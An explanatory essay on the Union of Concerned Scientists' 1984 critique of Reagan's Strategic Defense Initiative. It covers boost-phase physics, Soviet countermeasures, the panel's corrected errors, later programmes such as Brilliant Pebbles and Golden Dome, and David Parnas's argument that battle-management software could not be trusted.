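# The Fallacy of Star Wars: the Union of Concerned Scientists' 1984 case against the Strategic Defense Initiative

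## What did the book argue, and what was it answering?

*The Fallacy of Star Wars* (1984) is a paperback from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American science advocacy group. It examines President Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the United States against Soviet nuclear missiles, largely with weapons in space. The plan, officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and popularly known as "Star Wars", was a research programme with a proposed budget of $26 billion over five years. The scientists and policy analysts who wrote the book concluded that no such system could protect the American population from a full Soviet attack, and that trying to build one would make nuclear war more likely.

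### Reagan's proposal

In 1983 neither superpower could stop the other's missiles. Each relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate with whatever missiles survived a first strike. In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, the closing part of a televised address on 23 March, Reagan (1983) said that deterrence had worked but that he wanted something better than a threat of revenge. He called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and said the task might not be finished by the end of the century. He also acknowledged that defences paired with offensive weapons can look like part of "an aggressive policy". The UCS panel later built its strategic case on a similar objection.

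Four days later the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, went further, saying on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the systems Reagan had in mind were "not designed to be partial" and that the aim was a "thoroughly reliable and total" defence. The physicist Richard Garwin and the space-policy analyst John Pike printed his statement at length (Garwin and Pike (1984), in *History and current debate*), and the UCS panel adopted "total" as its name for the goal it was assessing.

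Reagan announced the plan without consulting his cabinet or the Defense and State departments, according to *A Shield in Space* (Lakoff and York, 1989), a critical history whose second author had been the Pentagon's first director of defence research and engineering. After the announcement, the Defense Department set up a study team under James Fletcher to examine the technology. Robert Jastrow, a physicist who supported the plan, reported in *The War Against "Star Wars"* (1984) that the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, had relayed the specialists' verdict as "probably could be done". Jastrow saw a stark contrast between the government's experts and the UCS panel.

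The difference was smaller than that. Fletcher's team called the survival of the system's own components under attack a critical issue, and wrote that the means of protecting them "remain to be worked out". Its deputy chairman, Major General John Toomay, said the members tended to be pessimistic about the technical objectives but thought the research well worth doing. He compared the gap between their assessment and their recommendation to that between the horse one bets on and the sentimental favourite. The UCS authors quoted him when they answered Jastrow in March 1985. They had also used the Fletcher team's published findings in their own estimates.

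### The panel and the paperback

The physicists Kurt Gottfried of Cornell and Henry Kendall of MIT chaired the missile-defence panel. Its scientists included Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had run the Manhattan Project's theoretical division; Garwin, who had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and advised presidents on science; Victor Weisskopf, a former director of CERN, the European physics laboratory; and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Noel Gayler, another member, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and headed the National Security Agency. Two policy specialists, Peter Clausen of the UCS and Richard Ned Lebow of Cornell, supplied much of the political analysis. Several members had experience of weapons work, though Jastrow and others objected that eminence in physics did not make a man a weapons engineer.

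The panel released its 106-page report, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Space-Based Missile Defense* (1984), in late March 1984. In October four of its members, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), published a condensed case in *Scientific American*, titled *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, and noted that they were drawing on a forthcoming book. That book, edited by John Tirman, followed at the end of the month. It opens with a history of space weapons, continues with a UCS study of anti-satellite weapons and ends with the study of missile defence. For the paperback, the UCS rewrote and updated both studies for lay readers and changed some of the numbers that opponents had attacked.

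The rest of the argument in *The Fallacy of Star Wars* depends on its study of anti-satellite weapons. According to Kirkus Reviews, the study found that existing weapons were primitive and threatened only satellites in low orbits, but that weapons able to reach high orbits were feasible, and that a new arms race would follow without a treaty against testing them. Missile defence would speed up that race, because a beam weapon that can hit missiles can also hit satellites. The energy such a beam delivers to each square metre falls with the square of the distance. A weapon that can deliver a given dose in one second at 4,000 kilometres therefore needs (36,000/4,000)², or 81, seconds to deliver it at 36,000 kilometres, where the most important warning and communications satellites orbit. Bethe and colleagues rounded this to 100 seconds. A defender would not have that long to hit a missile, but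 a satellite stays in orbit, so the beam can be held on it.

### Why cities need a near-perfect defence

A land-based missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States. Its engines burn during the first part of the flight, the boost phase, which for the missiles of 1984 lasted three to five minutes and ended 300 to 400 kilometres up, above the atmosphere. The missile is most vulnerable during this phase because it is large and fragile, infrared sensors can detect its flame from thousands of kilometres away, and it still carries all its warheads.

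After the engines burn out, a small manoeuvring vehicle called the "bus" releases the warheads one at a time, each towards its own target. It can also release decoys. Bethe and colleagues gave the example of a bus that carries 100 empty balloons of metallised plastic, each weighing 100 grams, and hides its warheads in identical balloons. The midcourse phase follows, a long coast through space. With no air to slow the light objects, balloons and warheads follow the same kind of path, and in a large attack the defender would face hundreds of thousands of objects. Friction slows the balloons and exposes the warheads only in the terminal phase, when everything falls back into the atmosphere and the warheads are close to their targets.

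A defence of missile silos can wait until the atmosphere has separated warheads from decoys, because silos are hardened and the warheads can come very near before it strikes. It can also fail often, since even if most of the silos are lost, the remaining missiles can still retaliate, and the attacker knows it. A city has neither advantage. A handful of warheads exploding at high altitude could devastate a large metropolitan area, and the attacker could design them to go off when an interceptor hits them. A defence of cities therefore has to destroy most of the attack before the atmosphere separates warheads from decoys, which in practice means during boost. It has to do so from space, because the curve of the earth hides the rising boosters from any ground the defender can use.

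A missile defence would have to be nearly perfect to protect American cities. The panel calculated that if Soviet planners aimed to kill as many people as possible, 5 percent of their ballistic missile warheads could immediately kill up to half of the US urban population. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 9,000 warheads on the Soviet missile force, so 5 percent is about 450. Even if a defence stopped 95 percent of the warheads, far more than anyone had achieved, such an attack would still leave tens of millions dead, not counting later deaths from fire and disease. Fewer people would die if the Soviets aimed at silos and airfields instead, but the panel thought an American effort to shield cities would push Soviet planners towards targeting cities.

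Supporters of SDI answered that several layers of defence could make up for the flaws in each. If three successive layers each stop 80 percent of what reaches them, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, gets through, which is about 70 of 9,000 warheads. Jastrow used this calculation to show how imperfect layers could add up to a nearly perfect shield. But it holds only if the second layer still stops 80 percent when the first performs badly. The panel thought this plainly false, because every missile that survives the boost phase can present the midcourse defence with up to ten warheads among many decoys. Failure in one phase makes failure in the next more likely, so the whole calculation depends on boost-phase interception.

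### Why the attempt itself might be dangerous

The two superpowers had been through a version of this argument in the 1960s, when both worked on interceptor missiles. American scientists, including Bethe and Garwin, objected that decoys could fool such systems and that extra missiles could overwhelm them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 largely settled the matter. It limited each country to a hundred ground-based launchers, around either its capital or a missile field. Lakoff and York write that both governments accepted this because neither had the technology for an effective defence, and because limits on defence removed a reason to add offensive missiles.

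The UCS panel drew its main historical lesson from the same years. The United States had developed missiles with several independently aimed warheads largely to get past Soviet defences. The treaty then restricted those defences, but the United States deployed the missiles anyway. The Soviet Union followed, and the number of warheads on both sides multiplied.

The panel expected SDI to set off the same process on a larger scale, because cautious military planners overrate the enemy's defence and underrate their own. In the panel's example, American analysts judge their shield 50 percent effective while Soviet analysts prepare for 90 percent. An attacker needs twice as many warheads to land the same number against a 50 percent defence, and ten times as many against a 90 percent defence. So the Soviet Union builds far more than it needs, and American planners, who know their shield's weaknesses,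 see the build-up as a threat and build more weapons in turn. The Soviet Union could start quickly because its 308 largest missiles, the SS-18s, carried at most ten warheads each under the SALT II arms agreement but had room for up to thirty. It could also turn to cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly too close to the ground for space weapons to hit.

The panel held that the ABM Treaty would not survive the program, since merely testing the space weapons would violate it. It argued that the limits on offensive missiles would also collapse, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept them while the other was building a defense against its missiles.

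The panel worried most about how a shield would affect a crisis. A mediocre shield would fail against a massive, well-planned first strike, but it might do fairly well against retaliation by a country that had already lost most of its missiles. It would therefore be most useful to the side that attacked first, so each government would fear waiting. Orbiting weapons would add to the pressure because they could destroy the other side's warning satellites. Bethe and colleagues compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914, which helped to bring on a war that few had planned.

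The panel thought the shield was hopeless but expected Moscow to fear it anyway, because Soviet officers, planning for the worst case, could not stake their country's survival on the opinion of American physicists that it would fail. That is a plausible prediction, but the evidence on it is mixed. Harvard Magazine's *Rush to Failure* (2000) reports the writer Frances FitzGerald's finding that Soviet defence spending did not rise significantly after Reagan's speech. This counts against the panel's claim that the harm would begin long before deployment. Nobody learned what a deployed shield would have provoked, since the United States had no system to deploy during Reagan's presidency.

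### The case for a partial defence

Before the book came out, supporters of SDI were already defending something more modest than Weinberger's total shield. They argued that a partial defence would strengthen deterrence, because Soviet planners could no longer be sure of destroying American missiles in a first strike, and that it would save lives if war came anyway. By 1985 the deterrence argument was official policy. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a directive from Reagan to his officials, described the programme's purpose as a more stable basis for deterrence. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had the world's only working missile defence, around Moscow, and was building a radar in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty. It said that American research would comply fully with the treaty, and that any deployment would come in phases, after consultation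 and negotiation with the Soviet government.

The panel replied that the deterrence argument, if sound, justified a different project, because protecting retaliatory missiles requires interceptors near the silos, not weapons in orbit. In their answer to Jastrow, the UCS authors conceded that silo defence was the one version of SDI that made technical sense, though they saw no present need for it. They also conceded that even a leaky defence complicates an attacker's plans, but only while the attacker's forces stay unchanged. Here they could cite the Hoffman panel, which had studied the strategic side of SDI for Reagan and expected the Soviet Union to keep building up its long-range offensive forces.

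On whether a defence would save lives, the panel returned to the 5 percent figure. It argued that with arsenals at their existing size, only a near-perfect defence would reduce deaths appreciably, and that a Soviet commander who expected few warheads to arrive would aim them at the largest cities. A moderately effective defence could begin to make a dramatic difference only if both sides first cut their forces to perhaps a tenth of that size, and the panel thought a race in defences would rule such cuts out. Some supporters argued instead that a defence would protect against accidental launches and terrorists. The panel answered that a radio-controlled destruct device on each missile would deal with accidents, and that a terrorist was unlikely to use an intercontinental missile when he could hide a bomb in a bale of marijuana.

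Much of the book's warning about strategic dangers depends on its technical judgement that the shield would be partial, fragile and slow to build. The panel wrote that there could hardly be serious objections to a fully effective, invulnerable defence if someone could put it in place overnight. A reader who believed that lasers and computers would soon make a better shield possible had less reason to accept those warnings.

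### What the panel wanted instead

The panel favoured continuing missile-defence research at the traditional level of spending and within the ABM Treaty, partly as insurance against a Soviet surprise. The administration said it was already doing this. The panel did not believe it, because presidents do not usually announce research projects from the Oval Office, and expected Soviet planners to be equally sceptical. The panel also wanted deep, verifiable cuts in offensive missiles and a negotiated ban on testing and using space weapons at any altitude. The two governments could renegotiate if the technology and the politics later changed.

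The UCS took this programme to the public on 30 May 1985, the date on Reagan's directive. More than 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences called on both superpowers to give up space-based defences, the Los Angeles Times reported in *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985). The signatories included 54 Nobel laureates. The campaign cost about $90,000 and included a full-page newspaper advertisement and a television spot in which a boy with a teddy bear sings to the stars until an explosion fills the screen. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985), Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign the statement, calling it "more polemic than science". He thought scientists should wait for the data. The UCS later published a sequel, *Empty Promise: The Growing Case Against Star Wars* (1986), again edited by Tirman.

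## Could the weapons have stopped a missile attack?

The UCS panel judged each proposed weapon in two steps. It first assumed the best performance that physical law allows. Sensors would find every target at once, no shot would miss, mirrors would be optically perfect, and the Soviet Union would leave its forces unchanged. This step needed no secret data because it relied on physical limits rather than the performance of real hardware. The panel then asked what Soviet engineers could do to defeat the weapon.

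The panel focused mainly on the boost phase, because midcourse defence looked unmanageable without a boost-phase defence. In excerpts published in The New York Review of Books, the panel estimated that a midcourse defence unable to track each object separately would have to send about a million homing vehicles at the whole cloud of warheads and decoys.

### The absentee problem

A satellite in low orbit circles the earth in about an hour and a half while the earth turns beneath it, so it passes close to any given missile silo only twice a day. Because of this "absentee problem," the defender has to pay for many satellites that are below the horizon for each one that is in range when an attack begins.

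A satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over one spot, but it would be about 39,000 kilometres from the Soviet silos. The smallest spot a mirror can focus on is roughly the wavelength of the light multiplied by the distance and divided by the mirror's width. Bethe and colleagues calculated that the mirror would have to be about 100 metres across to aim at a 50-centimetre spot by the infrared light of a booster's flame. The largest telescope mirrors of the time were about five metres across. The remaining options were weapons in low orbit, mirrors that relay a beam from the ground, or rockets that carry the weapon up when the attack begins.

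### The five candidates

Chemical lasers, which use hydrogen fluoride to make infrared light, had produced the brightest laser beams so far. The Defense Department planned to demonstrate a two-megawatt version by 1987. Bethe and colleagues assumed a 25-megawatt laser with a perfect ten-metre mirror, which could destroy a booster 3,000 kilometres away by keeping its beam on the booster for seven seconds. About 300 of these lasers in low orbit could destroy all 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles if hardening its boosters was the Soviet Union's only countermeasure. The main obstacle was that the Soviet Union could attack the lasers first. Edward Teller, a nuclear-weapons physicist who strongly supported SDI, agreed that lasers in space "won't fill the bill" for this reason.

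The excimer laser, which emits ultraviolet light, would stay on the ground with its heavy power supply. Its beam would go up to a five-metre mirror in the 36,000-kilometre orbit, down to a "fighting mirror" about 1,000 kilometres up, and from there to the booster. Air turbulence would spread the beam, so Garwin had suggested putting a small laser on a 900-metre arm ahead of the high mirror. The small laser would shine down through the air, and the ground laser would send back a much stronger beam with the distortion reversed, so that the air would cancel the distortion on the way up. By the time this beam arrived, the high mirror would have moved to where the small laser had been.

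Bethe and colleagues used this scheme to show how much power a laser defence would need:

- A hardened booster can withstand about 200 megajoules per square metre. The beam makes a spot one metre across, or about 0.8 square metres, so destroying one booster takes about 160 megajoules.
- For 1,400 boosters the total is about 225,000 megajoules. Losses in the air, at the mirrors and through cloud raise it tenfold, to 2.25 million.
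- Delivering that in 100 seconds takes 22,500 megawatts of laser light. A laser that turns 6 percent of its electricity into light would need 375,000 megawatts.

The scheme would need the output of 375 large power stations. Bethe and colleagues put the number at "more than" 300, or over 60 percent of American generating capacity. No known technology could store so much energy and release it instantly, so the government would have to build special plants. At $300 per kilowatt, these would cost over $100 billion. The scheme would also need about 400 fighting mirrors, which would be as exposed as any laser in orbit.

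The X-ray laser is a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin metal fibres, which emit a beam of X-rays in the microsecond before the explosion destroys them. It is light enough to launch from a submarine on warning of an attack, which avoids the absentee problem but leaves little time. The nearest usable waters are more than 4,000 kilometres from the silos, so the weapon would have to travel at least 940 kilometres before it had a line of sight to a booster burning out at an altitude of 200 kilometres. Even an ideal rocket would take about 120 seconds to cover that distance. The MX, a new American missile, burned for 150 to 180 seconds, so a Soviet equivalent would leave a minute at most to detect the launch, decide and fire. A faster-burning missile would leave no time, and if it burned out inside the atmosphere, the X-rays could not reach it.

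Lowell Wood, who led a weapons group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, replied that X-ray lasers could plausibly hit even fast-burning boosters, and at a cost that favoured the defence. He said that he and others had explained how in classified meetings, so the public could not check their explanation.

A particle beam would pass through a missile's skin and disrupt the electronics that guide it. The earth's magnetic field bends charged particles, so the weapon would have to fire neutral hydrogen atoms. Below about 150 kilometres, collisions with the air break these atoms apart and the magnetic field scatters the pieces, so a booster that burned out below that height would be safe. Jastrow answered that the beam could still hit the bus soon afterwards, with most of its warheads aboard. If the bus released them inside the atmosphere, drag would spoil their aim. That reply is fair for an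 attack on silos, which requires accuracy, but an inaccurate warhead can still destroy a city.

The last candidate was a small rocket that steers toward the heat of a booster's flame and collides with the booster. In June 1984, after three failures, the US Army used a heat-seeking interceptor to hit a dummy warhead more than 100 miles above the Pacific. Bethe and colleagues accepted that a direct hit would almost certainly destroy a booster. But these rockets travel at less than a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so a defender would need "uneconomically large numbers" in orbit to have enough of them close by. Friction would also blind their sensors inside the atmosphere.

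### Soviet countermeasures

A faster-burning booster would defeat the X-ray laser, the particle beam and the homing rocket. A report prepared for Fletcher's team found that a missile could burn out and release its warheads within 60 seconds while giving up no more than 20 percent of its payload. The UCS authors added that Sprint, an American interceptor of the 1970s, had already demonstrated the technology. Jastrow put the loss at a quarter to a third of the payload and said that such rockets overheat and tend to explode. He also said Fletcher's team had concluded that the Soviet Union could not deploy them before the twenty-first century.

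The Soviet Union could also build boosters without warheads or guidance, put them in cheap fake silos and launch them first to exhaust the defence. Nobody could tell these decoys from real missiles during boost. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that "any defensive system can be overcome with proliferation and decoys".

The weapons in orbit would have been easier targets than the missiles. A Soviet satellite travelling the opposite way around an American laser's orbit would meet it at about 16 kilometres per second. The satellite could release a swarm of one-ounce pellets, each able to pierce 15 centimetres of steel at that speed, and a much weaker impact would ruin a precision mirror. The Soviet Union could also park space mines, satellites that explode on command, near the American weapons in peacetime.

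Jastrow concentrated on the panel's weaker suggestions. He pointed out that spinning a missile, which spreads a laser's heat around its circumference, improves its protection by a factor of three at most and doesn't help against a laser that fires in sharp pulses. He also argued that a light push from a laser would expose an empty balloon, because it would recoil faster than one with a warhead inside. His article's only argument that the satellites could survive was Keyworth's assurance that promising new developments might protect them.

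### The panel's errors

Jastrow did more damage by disputing two numbers from the March report. The panel had calculated that a chemical-laser defence would need 2,400 satellites. Jastrow drew the Soviet missile fields on a sheet of celluloid, turned it over a polar map to imitate the earth's rotation, and found that about 200 would be enough. Computer studies at Livermore gave a figure of 90.

According to Jastrow, the panel's own estimate of the number of satellites needed fell in two steps as two mistakes were corrected. The panel had treated all the Soviet missiles as if they stood in one spot, when the fields stretched across 5,000 miles. Spreading them out put more satellites within range of some missiles, and the total fell to 800. The panel had also overlooked that a laser destroys a nearby booster faster than a distant one, and allowing for this lowered the total to 300.

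The other wrong number was the weight of the particle-beam weapon. The panel had widened the whole accelerator to get a wider beam, which brought its weight to 40,000 tons. An accelerator of about 25 tons is enough if magnets spread the beam after it leaves. The UCS authors replied to Jastrow that his 25 tons left out those magnets, which are much heavier than the accelerator, but they conceded both errors and said they had corrected them publicly within five weeks, at a Senate hearing in April 1984. At the same hearing Donald Kerr, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called the panel "totally in error" in at least one case, though he also thought it had done the country a service by raising the issues. Jastrow complained that the correction was too quiet, and months later a science magazine was still printing the figure of 2,400.

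The estimated cost of power plants for the excimer laser, by contrast, rose from $40 billion in March to over $100 billion in October. UCS counted only two errors in the March report, and this was not one of them, so the rise probably came from new assumptions. The panel's summary gave the $40 billion figure without showing the calculation, so it is hard to tell which assumptions changed.

Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked how many satellites the United States would have to add if the Soviet Union built more missiles. Ashton Carter, who had written a sceptical study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, assumed that twice the missiles would require twice the satellites. Canavan calculated that the number of satellites would need to grow only with the square root of the number of missiles, so four times the missiles would require only twice the satellites.

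The rule follows from geometry if the satellites and missiles are both spread evenly over a wide area. Doubling the number of satellites halves the area each must cover, which brings the targets closer. A beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so each laser needs only half as long to destroy each missile. Twice as many lasers, each working twice as fast, can therefore destroy four times as many missiles in the same time.

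Carter objected that Soviet missiles lay in a band, not all over the globe, and that lasers in orbit could not get as close to their targets as Canavan's rule required. Jastrow answered with Livermore's results, in which 60 satellites countered 1,400 missiles and 90 countered 2,800. For 2,800 missiles, Carter's rule gives 120 satellites and Canavan's gives 85, so Canavan's was closer to Livermore's figure for missiles spread out as they were in 1984.

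The UCS replied that the Soviet Union could put its new missiles in one place, where the number of lasers needed does rise in direct proportion to the number of missiles. It imagined a cluster of 3,000 small, fast-burning missiles costing about $50 billion in total. Livermore had found that 120 lasers could handle 1,400 clustered boosters in 150 seconds. The UCS multiplied that by 3,000/1,400 for the extra missiles and by 150/40 for the shorter time, which gave 964 lasers, or nearly $1 trillion at Jastrow's price of $1 billion each. Jastrow thought the missiles would cost at least $400 billion. He also doubted that Soviet planners would cluster them, since missiles launched together from one place would reach their targets at different times and give up surprise. For scattered, slower-burning missiles, he put the number of lasers at 88. By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about what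 the Soviet Union would build.

The errors weakened the first half of the panel's case. With 300 lasers instead of 2,400, the size of the fleet no longer made the chemical laser look absurd against a passive opponent. The second half of the case did not depend on either error, because a fleet of 90 lasers is easier to shoot down than one of 2,400, and a particle beam cannot reach a booster inside the atmosphere, however light the accelerator is.

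### What SDI learned and built

In 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, published a study of beam weapons by a group with access to classified data. The group concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work. Its findings were much closer to the panel's view than to Jastrow's, though it did not call the weapons impossible.

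SDI turned to the homing rockets that Bethe and colleagues had dismissed in a paragraph. Its Brilliant Pebbles design would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors. The first phase called for 4,600 of them at about $1.4 million each in 1991 prices, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026). Most plans assumed the interceptors could reach 6 kilometres per second, but the technology available when work began in 1987 could reach only 1 kilometre per second. A test of a 2-kilometre-per-second version failed in 1992. The government cancelled the programme in 1993 without putting any interceptors into service. Some of its technology was used in Clementine, a probe that orbited the moon.

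Canavan and Teller argued in 1990 that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective. They allowed 600 seconds to stop an SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, including the time it took to release its warheads. Lair and colleagues calculated from a space rocket based on the SS-18 that the missile's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. An interceptor that arrived near the end of the 600 seconds would reach the missile after it had released nine of its ten warheads. Garwin, who disputed Canavan and Teller's case at the time, estimated that a newer Soviet missile, the Topol, burned for 180 seconds. Russian data later put the figure at 186. That is still much longer than the 50-second burn debated in 1984, though no defence had given Moscow a reason to build a booster that fast.

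### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, soon named Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during their boost phase. Lair and colleagues estimated how many interceptors the system would need, using Canavan and Teller's published method.

Their calculation for four North Korean missiles illustrates the absentee problem. Suppose that each missile burns for 100 seconds and that the defence takes 30 seconds to detect it and fire. An interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres per second can then fly 280 kilometres in the remaining 70 seconds, so it can cover a circle of about 246,000 square kilometres. Satellites that pass over North Korea also pass over the whole band between its latitude and the same latitude south, an area of about 347 million square kilometres. Covering that band takes about 1,400 circles, so the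 defender needs about 1,400 interceptors for each missile and over 5,600 for all four.

| Attack | Time available to the defence, from launch | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles (hypothetical fast-burning type) | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles in one silo field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
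| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles in one silo field | 345 seconds, including 100 after burnout | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

These figures from Lair and colleagues assume one interceptor per missile and no misses. The four fast missiles require twice as many interceptors as the 34 slow ones, which supports the UCS panel's emphasis on fast-burning boosters. North Korea is not known to have such a fast-burning missile. Its Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, for which the same formula gives only about 410 interceptors.

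The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system like Golden Dome, the missile defense Trump ordered, would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the office assumed that stopping up to ten missiles launched together would take 7,800 satellites, which the government would have to replace about every five years because of atmospheric drag. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has given a figure of $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). He says that outside estimators simply multiply the cost of older systems. His plans are largely secret, so nobody outside the program can check his figure. He has also told Congress that the orbiting interceptors will not go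 into production if they prove unaffordable, Defense One (2026) reported.

Golden Dome's leaders now say they will first defend against a strike on the national leadership or an attack by a country such as North Korea. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles. A defence that stopped 95 percent of them would let one through, whereas the same success rate against the Soviet force of 1984 would have let through about 450 warheads. North Korea is also much less able to overwhelm the defence with extra missiles. But its missiles may carry several warheads and sophisticated decoys, and the absentee problem applies to a small country as much as to a large one. Lamb and Grego (Grego works for the UCS) conclude that there is no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or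 Chinese attack.

Launch has become much cheaper since the 1980s. Newsweek reported in 1985 that SDI would not be remotely affordable unless the price of reaching orbit fell from $3,000 a pound to about $300. SpaceX now charges about $1,900 a pound, and its own cost may be below $400, which would meet the old target after inflation. Lair and colleagues estimate that launch makes up about $3 million of the $4.3 million cost of each satellite, so cheaper launches would greatly reduce the total. But to be generous to the defence, they assumed a very low price of $1.3 million for the interceptor. The Pentagon pays roughly $30 million for each of its existing ship-launched interceptors, and at a price close to that, launch would be a minor expense. Cheaper launches also wouldn't reduce the number of satellites needed. If North Korea replaced the Hwasong-15 with a missile that burned for 100 seconds,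 the United States would need almost fourteen times as many interceptors to stop it.

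## Could anyone have trusted the battle-management software?

Even if its weapons worked, a missile defence would have needed computers to run it, because an attack would last about half an hour and leave people no time to choose each target. Programs would have to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons, check which shots had hit and fire again. The Pentagon called this work battle management.

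The Union of Concerned Scientists gave battle-management software only a few paragraphs in its March 1984 report. Tracking as many as hundreds of thousands of objects would take hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, of arithmetic operations per second, but hardware was improving quickly and the panel thought fast enough computers might come. The programs worried the panel more. Engineers would have to write the rules for recognising a decoy long before a war, when they could only guess what decoys the Soviet Union would use. A flaw in those rules might send far too many weapons after oddly equipped decoys, or away from warheads. Testing could not rule this out, because no simulation could reproduce the strain of a real nuclear attack. The panel wrote that testing a program only widens the range of conditions in which people can rely on it.

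Software was a small part of the panel's case, which was mainly about physics. The panel's first estimates for lasers and satellites assumed error-free software, so its physical objections did not depend on bad programming. The software objection was first stated in full in 1985, by a man the Pentagon had hired to help solve the problem.

### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. The SDI Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, appointed him to a nine-member panel on battle-management computing at $1,000 a day. He went to its first meeting, thought the problem over and resigned on 28 June 1985, as Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. He said he did not object to weapons development in general. The eight short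 essays he sent with his resignation came out later that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

The essays begin by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In most traditional machines, a small change in input makes a small change in output, so engineers can test a few cases and infer how the machine will behave in all the cases in between. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can send it down a different path. Programmers cope by trial and error. They release a program when the rate at which they find new errors is low enough for managers to accept, and they correct the rest as users run into them.

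Parnas then listed six features of the battle-management software and drew a consequence from each:

- The program must recognise targets and decoys whose behaviour nobody can know before the battle. Programmers have to make assumptions about targets in order to decide how often to read a sensor and how to filter out noise. If the enemy changes its weapons on the day, those assumptions become errors.
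- The attacker may destroy or jam any part of the network. Programs had kept running through equipment failures only where the failures were rare, independent and familiar from experience, and where there was spare capacity and deadlines could slip.
- Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before using it. Military aircraft software goes through ground and flight tests after even minor changes, and errors still turn up in combat.
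- The war would be too short for repairs. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.
- The computing has strict deadlines, but the amount of it depends on the attack. Programmers usually build a schedule around the worst case, and here they could not work out what the worst case was.
- The software must join many kinds of sensors and weapons, each with a large program of its own that its makers will keep changing. It would be bigger than anything yet attempted.

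In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Kevin Bowyer (2002), a computer scientist who built a teaching course around the dispute, reduced this to three premises. First, nobody could know the specification (the exact statement of what the program must do) with any confidence, because it depended on what an intelligent enemy decided. Second, nobody could test the program realistically, because that would take sensor data from an attack that had not happened. Third, nobody could repair it during the attack. So nobody could build the software and be confident that it would work the first time it was needed.

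The sixth feature, size, is not one of the premises. Parnas thought size made everything harder, but he said his argument did not depend on it. A much shorter program would still have to face an unknown attack without rehearsal.

Parnas's conclusion was also narrower than the newspaper headline. He accepted that a battle-management program might happen to work, but denied that anyone could have good reason to believe in advance that it would. His standard for such belief was the everyday confidence a driver has that the car will start when he turns the key. This standard mattered because the shield was meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the American government would have to keep its nuclear missiles if it could not trust the shield. Other essays argued that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof would not provide that confidence.

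Commander James Offutt, the SDI official who received the resignation, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable enough. He said SDI was a research programme set up to find better methods and that computer simulation would make realistic testing possible.

### Choosing a simpler system

The rest of the panel reported in December 1985 and came to the opposite conclusion. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) judged that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years. But it agreed with Parnas that large programs always contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of war. It also thought that the designs it had seen from SDI's contractors would probably fail. The contractors had worked out the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra costing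 less than 5 percent of the total, so their designs required software too complicated to write or test.

The panel recommended changing the system so that its software had less to do. Fletcher's team had described an ideal defence in which every sensor and weapon shared one complete picture of the battle. The panel instead proposed small battle groups of satellites, arranged like a military chain of command. Satellites a few hundred kilometres apart might exchange tracking data every hundredth of a second, while the commanders above them would get a summary every second or so. A weapon has no immediate use for details of events outside its range, so the groups could work mostly alone.

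This would waste some shots, since two satellites might fire at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, the defence needed about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one. But engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel pointed out that the United States already relied on this reasoning for its own nuclear missiles. Nobody had ever fired them all at once, but if a missile hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners could expect a similar share of hits in war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

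The panel also wanted programs that could keep working despite their own errors. A battle group could attach a margin of error to each number it passed on. A report of 600 launches, give or take 400, would show that the sensors disagreed, while a report of 600, give or take 4, might justify switching on the defence.

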